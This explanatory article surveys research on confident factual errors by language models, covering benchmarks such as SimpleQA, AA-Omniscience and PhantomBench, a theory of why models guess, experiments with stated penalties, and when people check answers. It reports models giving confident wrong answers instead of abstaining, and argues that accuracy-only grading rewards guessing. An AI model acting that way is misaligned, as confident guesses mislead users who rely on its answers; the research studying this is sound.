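# Confident AI errors on trivial and consequential questions: how the stakes affect what people check, repeat and measure

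## What is a confident error, and what makes a question trivial or consequential?

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to generate new text. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and the "AI Overviews" above Google's search results, and people use both to look up facts. Some of the answers are wrong but often read just like correct ones.

Google's AI Overview, for example, said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. Now suppose a chatbot said that an adult may take 6,000 mg of acetaminophen (paracetamol) in a day. The US drug regulator, the FDA, puts the maximum at 4,000 mg in 24 hours and warns that too much can cause liver failure and death. The two errors would look alike on a screen,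 since both give a precise figure in a short sentence without an "I think". But someone who took the wrong dose could die, while the wrong year would harm almost nobody.

Errors like the wrong museum year may still matter if they shape habits that people carry over to questions about doses. That depends on whether several separate claims about models and people are true, and we need a few terms to state those claims properly.

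### The basic terms

A *confident error* is a wrong answer whose text gives the reader no sign of doubt that would prompt a check. An error is still confident if it appears above a general notice, such as the reminder Google prints under every overview that AI can make mistakes. The notice appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it gives readers no reason to check one answer rather than another.

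Researchers mostly write about *hallucination*, a word with several meanings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", while *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any factually incorrect output. Other writers reserve it for statements with no basis in the training text or the prompt. The Marley answer might not qualify under that definition, because Google linked to a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987, but the error's origin makes no difference to someone who repeats the wrong year.

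The tone of an answer is also a poor guide to what happened inside the model. Simhi and colleagues sort errors by knowledge and certainty. Knowledge is whether the model holds the right answer in its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Certainty is a score, such as the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Any combination can occur. A model may lack the fact and still give a wrong answer with a high score. It may also answer correctly every time someone asks directly, then give a wrong answer with a high score when the same question arrives in a different setting. So a confident error does not prove that the model lacked the fact. Readers normally never see the score, and a flat statement does not prove that it was high.

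Instead of guessing, a model can decline to answer (*abstention*), for example by saying that it does not know. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline when they should, counts "I am not sure" as abstention, and also a reply that points out a flaw in the question. It does not count a reply that answers the question as written without enough caveats. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a research survey, adds *partial abstention*, in which the model says that it cannot answer and then offers a guess. A model can also give a less precise answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as replies to a question about a date. The vaguer reply commits the model to less and shows the reader how little information the model has.

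*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers given with that confidence are right. In numbers:

- Of 100 answers that a model gives at 90% confidence, about 90 should be right.
- If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The same standard applies at every confidence level, so answers at 80% confidence, the example in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), should be right 80% of the time. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that is right half the time and assigns its answers 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also does not prevent confident errors. A well-calibrated model answering at 90% confidence still gives about ten wrong answers in every 100, and if it states all 100 flatly, with no percentage attached, those ten are confident errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents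 an instrument for rating how reliable a model seems to its users, notes that calibration is a property of the model's internal probabilities, which users do not automatically learn.

*Checking* means consulting anything beyond the AI's own answer before relying on it or repeating it, such as a search engine, a reference book, a pharmacist or a second chatbot. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) use a similar definition in *The Decision to Verify*, where a browser extension logged visits to web pages and to other AI systems. Asking the same chatbot again does not count as checking, though it sometimes helps. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, they got three different dates, which would warn a user not to trust the answers. But asking again can also give false reassurance. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes a model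 that kept choosing the same wrong antibiotic, one with known risks for pregnant women, even when the answer options were reordered.

*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong AI answer, and *underreliance* means rejecting a right one. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a state of mind. They also count it as overreliance when people hand over decisions they should have kept, but the narrower definition is enough for factual questions.

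Failing to check is easy to confuse with overrelying. If two people each accept a chatbot's answer without checking and only one answer is wrong, only the person who accepted the wrong answer has overrelied. Someone else may check the museum year, find the Wikipedia page with two dates, and still believe it was 1987. Simple counts of agreement don't distinguish these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, warns that the rate at which people agree with an AI is little guide to how its advice influenced them or when they were right.

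### Stakes, obscurity and difficulty

People call a question trivial because nothing depends on the answer, because its subject is obscure, or because it is easy to answer. A question can have any one of these properties without the others.

The *stakes* of a question are the loss that follows, for anyone, if someone acts on a wrong answer or passes it on. A *trivial question* has low stakes, however hard the answer is to find. A *consequential question* has high stakes, such as one about a drug dose, a legal deadline or the location of a polling place. The loss can also differ between wrong answers to the same question. If a chatbot gives the daily acetaminophen limit as 3,000 mg, someone may be left with a headache, but if it gives 6,000 mg, they risk liver damage.

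An *obscure fact* is one that appears rarely in the text a model was trained on. For example, most birthdays of private individuals appear in few documents or none. Obscurity is not directly connected to importance, as the table shows.

| | Fact that appears often in training text | Obscure fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Has Paris hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo? | In what year did Bob Marley's home become a museum? |
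| **High stakes** | How much acetaminophen may an adult take in 24 hours? | May a patient take rilpivirine, an HIV drug, at the same time as an antacid? |

The sorting into columns is partly guesswork, because few people outside the companies that build the models can count how often a fact appears in the training text. The bottom right cell matters most. The rilpivirine question there comes from *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which took its questions from real consultations and teaching materials at a Beijing hospital. The reference answer is no, because antacids reduce the absorption of the drug, and the patient should leave four hours between the two. Another question from the paper concerns ainuovirine, also an HIV drug, which patients should take on an empty stomach because food raises its concentration in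 the blood and therefore the risk of side effects. Presumably far fewer documents discuss ainuovirine and food than discuss the acetaminophen limit, and a patient taking the drug needs the answer every day. Rare diseases follow the same pattern, and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) singles them out as conditions with sparse training text for which clinical expertise is most critical.

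*Difficulty for a human* is another separate matter. Few people can give the atomic weight of selenium from memory, but the fact isn't obscure, because every periodic table prints it. Counting letters is easy for people, yet models can get it wrong. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got answers such as 2 and 3, though a six-year-old can see that there is one. Difficulty also varies with the reader. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) observes that an error may look plausible to a patient and obvious to a doctor. And a question can be hard to answer from memory but easy to look up. Yazan and colleagues asked people which country has the most forest per head. Most people would have to guess, but they could find the answer with a search engine in about a minute.

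Difficulty matters because it largely determines whether a person can spot an error without checking. Anyone who can count will catch a wrong number of Ds, but almost nobody will notice that the year given for a museum is wrong.

Another weakness of the table is that it assigns stakes to the question, when they depend on what the asker means to do with the answer. Somebody who wants the museum year for a pub quiz risks one point. If the same person prints 1987 in a guidebook, the error reaches every reader, some of whom will copy it, and the publisher may have to correct the next edition. A model that receives only the question cannot tell these uses apart. The asker may not know the stakes either, since they may use a year learned for a quiz in a book much later. A medical or legal topic is also only a rough sign of high stakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*,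 the source of the Olympics question, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) also asked participants whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. The answer tells a Colorado homeowner with a barrel under the gutter whether they are breaking the law, but very little depends on it for a participant in an experiment.

### From a wrong museum year to a wrong dose

The argument that trivial errors matter runs through four claims:

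1. Models make confident errors on obscure facts.
2. People check answers less when little depends on them.
3. People believe the errors that they do not check, and repeat some of them.
4. The experience changes how people treat answers to consequential questions.

Hu and colleagues note that current models do make such errors, but each of the other claims could still be false. Out of habit, people might always check or never check, whatever the stakes. They might believe the wrong museum year but forget it by the evening, before telling anyone. They might judge a chatbot's answers about history separately from its answers about pharmacology, so that their opinion of one doesn't affect their opinion of the other.

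We have good reason to expect the second claim to hold, because checking takes time and is worthwhile only if the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the loss from a wrong answer, exceeds the value of that time. Suppose a check takes 10p worth of a woman's time and always catches an error, and she thinks the chatbot has a 5% chance of being wrong. If she has a £1 bet on the museum year, her expected loss is 5p, so she should skip the check. If she has a £10,000 legal claim that lapses after a certain date, her expected loss is £500, so she should look the date up. This calculation leaves out losses to other people, who have no say in whether she checks. That matters for the third claim, because the people she repeats an answer to may have more to lose from an error than she does.

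The sum also depends on how likely the woman thinks an error is, so trivial questions could affect consequential ones by changing that estimate. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models of reliance that use the same quantities: how often people think the system is right, how often they think they would be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. On the figures above, skipping the check on her legal deadline would make sense only if she put the chance of error below one in 100,000. Someone who did this arithmetic would not easily go from leaving museum years unchecked to leaving deadlines unchecked. The fourth claim is more plausible for people who go by habit or by a general impression that the chatbot is usually right.

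That impression can rise or fall. Suppose the woman asks ten questions about museums and gets one wrong answer. If she doesn't notice the error, she remembers ten correct answers instead of nine and trusts the chatbot more than its accuracy justifies. If she does notice, her trust falls. Her estimate may then be more accurate, or it may drop so low that she relies on the chatbot too little. Ibrahim and colleagues list distrust after past errors as one possible cause of such underreliance.

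Whether she ends up trusting the chatbot too much or too little should depend a good deal on how hard the question is for her. She can easily spot a miscounted letter, so errors on easy questions should mostly lower her trust. She won't notice a wrong date for an obscure museum unless she looks it up, and she probably won't bother when so little is at stake, so errors of that sort should leave her trust too high. When she asks about the limit for a medicine, she may accept a wrong answer of 6,000 mg if she trusts the chatbot too much, or dismiss the correct answer of 4,000 mg if she trusts it too little.

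## How often do models answer obscure questions wrongly instead of admitting ignorance, and why?

On a current test of hard factual questions, the most accurate model gives a wrong answer to about one question in eight. When it doesn't answer correctly, it guesses wrongly more often than it declines to answer. Some other models hardly ever guess. These figures come from tests that sort a model's replies to thousands of short questions, and they are easy to misread if you don't know how the sorting works.

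### How short-answer tests count errors

OpenAI released SimpleQA, one of the best-known tests, in late 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced it, describes 4,326 short questions on subjects from science and geography to television. One asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Another language model compares each reply with a reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The designers wanted questions that models of the time found hard, and GPT-4o and Claude both got fewer than half right.

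The third grade separates a model that guesses from one that declines. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

- GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%.
- o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%.

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

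Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong, and its mix of questions was lopsided. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) corrected the set and cut it to 1,000 questions. It is designed for models running without tools such as web search, so the score reflects what a model holds in its parameters. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test built from questions that many users care about. The questions were selected to be hard for models even though every answer appears in Wikipedia, so a fact's presence there evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can recall it.

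The newest figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A software agent wrote the test's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering, then filtered them to try to keep only those that require an expert. One question is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain as not attempted. Models get no tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than a wrong answer.

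Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions. Jackson and colleagues report three measures:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right, so a model with a high rate can still make few errors. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets eight wrong and declines two. Its hallucination rate is 80%, but only 8% of its replies are wrong. A weaker model that gets 20 right, gets 24 wrong and declines 56 has a hallucination rate of 30% but makes three times as many errors.

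The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores abstentions. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

### The newest scores

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, with 79% accuracy and an index of 67 (the company now calls the index a "net score"). The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The same subtraction gives the error rates of earlier leaders. The row for Fable 5.1 comes from the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard before Fable 5.2's release, and the row for GPT-5.5 comes from an older edition. The two 2025 rows use figures from Jackson and colleagues.

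| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Most published scores are whole numbers, so the figures derived from them could be off by about a point for wrong answers and by several points for the hallucination rate. The editions are also not strictly comparable, because with version 1.1, launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, which makes the gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 more impressive.

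Most of the improvement in the table came from models knowing more. Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers mainly because it has to guess less often. It declines or partly answers about as many questions as Fable 5.1 did, and far fewer than Claude 4.1 Opus did in 2025. For someone reading its answers, the useful number is probably the share of given answers that are wrong. Excluding partly correct answers, that share is 12 out of 91 (about 13%) for Fable 5.2, compared with 37 out of 94 (39%) for GPT-5.5.

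Artificial Analysis lists Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, with hallucination rates of 4%. Argon therefore answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. Its index is no higher than 64, the score of the third-placed entry, and with so few errors that limits its accuracy to about 66%. So Argon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2 but gives the reader far fewer wrong answers to catch. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell between the two on the earlier leaderboard, which it led with an index of 44. Its accuracy was no higher than 65%, so it answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly.

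A low hallucination rate alone proves little, because a model can get one by declining to answer most questions. That is presumably how MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, got the lowest rate on the earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, 1%.

The test uses questions chosen because models fail them, so the risk of a wrong answer is much smaller for an easier question, such as which city has hosted more Olympics. The error rates are still useful for comparing models, and they show that some of the best models often give confident wrong answers about expert-level facts, even when explicitly asked to decline if unsure.

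### Obscure facts and invented ones

AA-Omniscience can't show by itself that rarity is the problem, because a question for experts need not concern an obscure fact. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) comes closer. It tested five openly available models on 791,060 little-documented facts in Arabic and English, and each model failed to show knowledge of 67 to 93% of them, depending on the language. The models also lacked mostly the same facts. For any two model families, both lacked 75 to 91% of the facts that at least one lacked. A person who checks one chatbot's answer about an obscure fact by asking another will therefore often ask a model with the same gap. The second model may still help, since two models that lack a fact can give different wrong answers, and the disagreement would warn the person.

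Programming languages allow a rough comparison between common and rare material. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models for code in four languages and counted responses that used functions or packages that don't exist. GPT-5 made such errors in 29% of its responses in Python, a very widely used language, and in 62% of its responses in Elixir, a less common one. Nearly every model did best in Python, but the gap was much smaller for some stronger models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had error rates of 20% in Python and 23% in Elixir. The languages also differ in ways other than popularity, so this comparison only suggests that rarity matters.

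The same researchers ran a more controlled experiment with 350 short questions. Some asked about real but niche items, such as the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist or the identifier of a research paper with six citations. Others used the same templates for invented paintings and papers. Models declined more often on the invented items and gave more wrong answers on the niche ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a niche item appears in the training text often enough to seem familiar but too rarely for the model to learn the answer. The model would then have some chance of guessing right. An invented title would be easier to recognize as unknown because it never appears in the training text.

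*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) used invented concepts on a much larger scale. The researchers' program split real terms and names and recombined the pieces, then discarded any result that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. This left 62,411 concepts, including "entermolecule chemistry", the drug-like name "Clutterine" and the "Delta Air train crash". Any answer that treats one of these as real is wrong, so the researchers needed no answer key. They counted a reply as a hallucination whenever the model did not abstain, which differs from the definition in AA-Omniscience.

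Models were more likely to accept an invented concept as real when the question presumed that it existed. Jung and Gonen found that six widely used small models did so 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether the concept existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer commercial model, showed a wider gap on a subset of invented terms, at 6.3% for existence and 41.6% for meaning. Asked where the invented Delta Air train crash took place, Gemma 3 12B replied that it was also known as the North Tarrytown train disaster and had happened in North Tarrytown, New York. People who look up an unfamiliar term usually ask what it means, so they tend to use the wording that leads to more errors.

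Neither size nor specialization reliably kept the 23 models that Jung and Gonen tested from hallucinating about invented terms. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 explained invented terms 51% of the time, compared with 26% for the 8-billion version. MedGemma, a medical model, hallucinated about half as often on invented medical terms as its general-purpose counterpart, but BioMistral, another medical model, did worse than its counterpart. SaulLM, trained for legal work, accepted 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it was built on.

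Some of the models that did well often decline to answer. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest overall rate of the six main models, at 7.3%, but it and the other cautious models also tended to abstain more on real, common concepts. Jung and Gonen also found false statements about related matters in 11 of the 64 replies they inspected in which a model had abstained.

Wrong answers about invented concepts such as entermolecule chemistry harm nobody, so the results matter only if they carry over to real obscure facts. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented concepts, rare ones (at most 15 appearances in the document collection) and common ones (at least 500). Abstention rates on invented concepts correlated strongly with those on rare concepts (0.78) but only weakly with those on common ones (0.31).

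This is compatible with the finding that models handle invented items better than niche ones. The correlation shows that models cautious about invented concepts are also cautious about rare ones, but the error rates could still differ. The invented items also differ between the studies, since PhantomBench reuses fragments of real terms, which may be as familiar to a model as a niche painting. If Fan and colleagues are right about the effect of traces, tests with wholly invented names make models look safer than they are on real but obscure subjects, such as the HIV drug ainuovirine, which has left some traces in the training text.

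### What web search and longer reasoning change

SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and the FACTS test all exclude web search, but many chatbots now use it. Search greatly improves accuracy on short questions with findable answers. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. A model can't score much higher because about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong.

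Jung and Gonen also noticed that commercial chatbots with search often decline to explain invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. They doubt that search solves the problem, because a rare but real term may return a few pages that the model then misreads, and hospitals or security agencies may have to switch search off for privacy.

Search helps less when the answer is longer. HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and code, each with two follow-ups. Except in the coding part, models must cite a source for every factual claim, and a claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it. On average, web search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2% and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%.

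Nearly all the sources were real once the models could search. On research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. But the cited source still did not support 29.5% of its claims, and for GPT-5.2 the figure was 51.6%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. Unsupported claims of this kind are hard to spot because a reader who clicks the link finds a real paper on the right subject. Google's AI Overviews can fail in a similar way, as the Bob Marley answer and its Wikipedia link showed.

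HalluHard's hallucination rates are much higher than those of short-answer tests partly because it has a stricter standard, which counts a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination. The models it tested date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are better at recognizing gaps in their knowledge. In Fan and colleagues' short-question experiment, GPT-5.2 declined to answer much more often with reasoning than without. In PhantomBench, the reasoning models mostly did worse than the others. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* found that models did up to twice as much reasoning on facts they did not know, and that in every model at least 98.8% of that extra effort ended in a wrong answer. Reasoning can work out what follows from known facts, but it can't deduce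 an isolated fact such as the size of a painting.

### Why models guess

In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude suggested an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The letters stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. The researchers attribute such answers first to how a model learns from text and then to how developers grade it.

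A model's training begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The result is a *base model*. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof turns the model into a judge of statements. It counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. The judge then faces a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. The theorem is:

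error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The second term is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small.

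The factor of two is easiest to see when the judge passes a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the judge's test, and the judge passes one only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The model therefore produces a false statement that passes at least twice as often as it appears in the test. So anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart makes the model generate false ones.

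Birthdays are hard to tell apart because they follow no pattern. Knowing a million of them does not help anyone work out the next. So the error rate depends on how many birthdays the model never saw, and a method due to Alan Turing estimates that from the facts it saw exactly once:

1. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person.
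2. Turing's method estimates a 200/1,000, or 20%, chance that the next mention of a birthday would concern somebody new.
3. For a new person, the model has nothing to go on, and a random date is right once in 365 tries.
4. A base model that fills in dates as readily as its training text does will therefore get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The same theorem explains why models rarely miss the capital of a country. Every capital appears many times in the training data, so the share of facts seen once is close to zero, and so is the theorem's minimum error rate. That share is an estimate of how much the model never saw, so the facts seen once need not be the ones it gets wrong.

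This result assumes that the facts are arbitrary and that questions arrive with the same frequencies as in training, a setting that the researchers themselves call stylized. It also doesn't cover every confident error. For example, models have often invented titles of books and articles, even though real titles usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a second cause, which is that the model represents the material poorly. They explain miscounted letters in the same way, since models process text in chunks (*tokens*) instead of letters. The result may also not cover wrong answers to questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, or the errors described by Simhi and colleagues, in which a model gives a wrong answer to a question that it can answer correctly in another setting.

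The floor applies to base models, and companies train their models further before releasing them. That later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and a model that always said so would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

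The researchers found that only one of ten influential tests gave any credit for admitting ignorance. That test, WildBench, may still score a guess higher than an admission of ignorance. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 out of 10 for a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Developers choose data and training methods partly by such scores, so the incentive to guess can affect how the finished model behaves.

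Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models each question twice and changed the answer to "I don't know" if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score under a scoring rule that deducted a point for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that removed many errors.

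The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize caution, but not that they cause today's models to guess, since nobody trained matching models under different grading systems and compared them. Three of the four authors also work or have worked for OpenAI, and it is more comfortable for a developer to blame shared tests than its own choices. The tests can't be the only cause, because developers already respond to them differently. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most SimpleQA questions and Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses, although both came out when accuracy was the main measure on leaderboards.

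Other researchers attribute the problem to training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that training on human ratings can treat an abstention as unhelpful, and that training on questions with checkable answers usually rewards an abstention no more than a wrong answer. Tests create the same incentive, but training applies it to the model directly, so fairer leaderboards would not remove it unless developers also changed their rewards. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, offers some evidence that later training matters. Among four related families of small open models, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was about nine percentage points higher after training on preferred and rejected replies than just before it.

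### Do models become more careful when errors are costly?

If models guess because grading usually doesn't penalize wrong guesses, they might stop when someone tells them it will. But a mild request is sometimes not enough. DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues three different birthdays even though their prompt had asked for a date only if the model knew it.

Researchers have tested stronger versions that state a scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. An answer with probability *q* of being right earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* points on average, which is positive only if *q* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). A model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above 50% if an error loses 1 point, above 90% if it loses 9, and above 99% if it loses 99.

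In early tests, models were poor at deciding when to refuse. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and other sources. Telling the models that they would lose 8 points for an error improved their scores only slightly. In an extreme version with graduate-level science questions, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6 to 42% of the time. They also refused some questions under scoring rules where even random guessing would have gained points on average.

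The models could do the arithmetic, since they refused 93 to 99% of the time when Wu and colleagues replaced the questions with a plain gamble under the same extreme rule. They also did much better on the exam questions when the researchers split the task into separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and deciding. On the hardest questions, with an 8-point penalty, this raised GPT-4o's score from −3.21 to −0.05. The models seem to have had most of the necessary skills but didn't combine them until prompted to work in steps.

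Newer models did no better on similar tests. *Honesty over Accuracy* gave 11 leading models mathematics, medical and science questions and raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 points. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and asked the models how confident they were. Neither their stated confidence nor their decisions to answer changed much, even when the models were told to use their confidence to decide.

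Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions to answer or decline and applied the formula above to their stated confidence instead. On a very hard exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, this improved every model's score. GPT-5-nano went from −0.69 to almost 0 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. So the models' stated confidence held information that they had not used. That confidence was still too high, since no model in this comparison scored above 0, which it could have got by declining every question.

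On obscure facts, a model's stated confidence may be a weaker guide to whether its answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measured how well different signals separated right from wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On SimpleQA, the confidence that Gemma 3 27B reported in words or numbers scored about 0.55, while a signal computed from the probabilities of the answer's words scored 0.62. Across most of the models and datasets, reported confidence predicted whether the model would go on to answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the model was right. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" may therefore mainly reveal how committed it is to answering.

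Kalai and colleagues got more encouraging results in 2026 when they added the scoring rule to SimpleQA questions for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the required confidence rose. With a 1-point penalty, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions by default, but only 1.5% when told that guessing carried no penalty. However, with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four larger models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

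The type of question may explain part of the difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* and Wang and colleagues used exam questions that call for reasoning, and a model that has worked through a problem already has an answer to give. SimpleQA asks for bare facts. The wording of the prompt also matters. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with a prompt that stated a required confidence of 75%. Adding one line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, abstention fell by less than one percentage point when the required confidence went from 50% to 90%, although it should have risen.

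The models responded to the option to abstain but hardly at all to the size of the penalty for an error. Even when Moon told them how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold, they barely responded to the threshold. These models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and leading models are far more capable, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to them. The experiment still shows why a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model adjusts to the stakes.

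That caution applies to the newest scores too. AA-Omniscience instructs every model to decline rather than answer wrongly, and Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate shows that a leading model can follow that instruction. The test never varies the stakes of an error, so it can't show whether Argon would decline more readily when unsure about a drug dose than about a museum. None of the experiments with stated penalties included Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

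People who ask a chatbot about medicines don't usually state a penalty for wrong answers, so the model would have to infer the stakes from the subject. *Honesty over Accuracy* included medical exam questions, and the models still answered nearly all of them with a stated penalty of 100 points for each error.

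## Do people check AI answers more when more is at stake?

Models mostly don't become more careful when an error would have serious consequences, so the people who read their answers have to be careful instead. The evidence suggests that people take more care when more depends on an answer, but the measured effect is small, and the experiments that varied the stakes did not record whether anyone looked the answer up.

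### When is a check worth its cost?

The woman with a £1 bet and a £10,000 legal claim had good reason to skip one check and make the other. With *p* for the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* for the loss if she acts on a wrong answer and *c* for the cost of checking, the rule is to check when:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an answer has a 9% chance of being wrong (*p*) and checking it takes $2 worth of a user's time (*c*). The break-even loss is *c*/*p*, or about $22, so she should skip the check if a wrong answer would cost her $1 and make it if the loss would be $100.

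The break-even loss depends on the model's accuracy. If a check costs $2, the break-even loss is about $5 for GPT-5.5, which got 39% of the answers it gave on AA-Omniscience wrong, and about $15 for Claude Fable 5.2, which got 13% wrong. It therefore makes sense to check a better model less, even though a larger share of its errors then gets through.

The rule works only if people know *p* for the answer in front of them, and often they don't. Kim and colleagues gave people hard questions together with a model's answer. When the answer came without sources or an explanation, participants agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. They also spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, and they don't expect wrong answers to be more convincing in general. Still, on questions like these, readers can't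 judge *p* from how plausible an answer sounds.

The rule also assumes that the person who decides whether to check bears the loss. A blogger who copies a ferry time from a chatbot may lose a dollar's worth of reputation if the time is wrong, so checking it isn't worth $2 to her. But each reader who misses the ferry may lose a $100 hotel booking.

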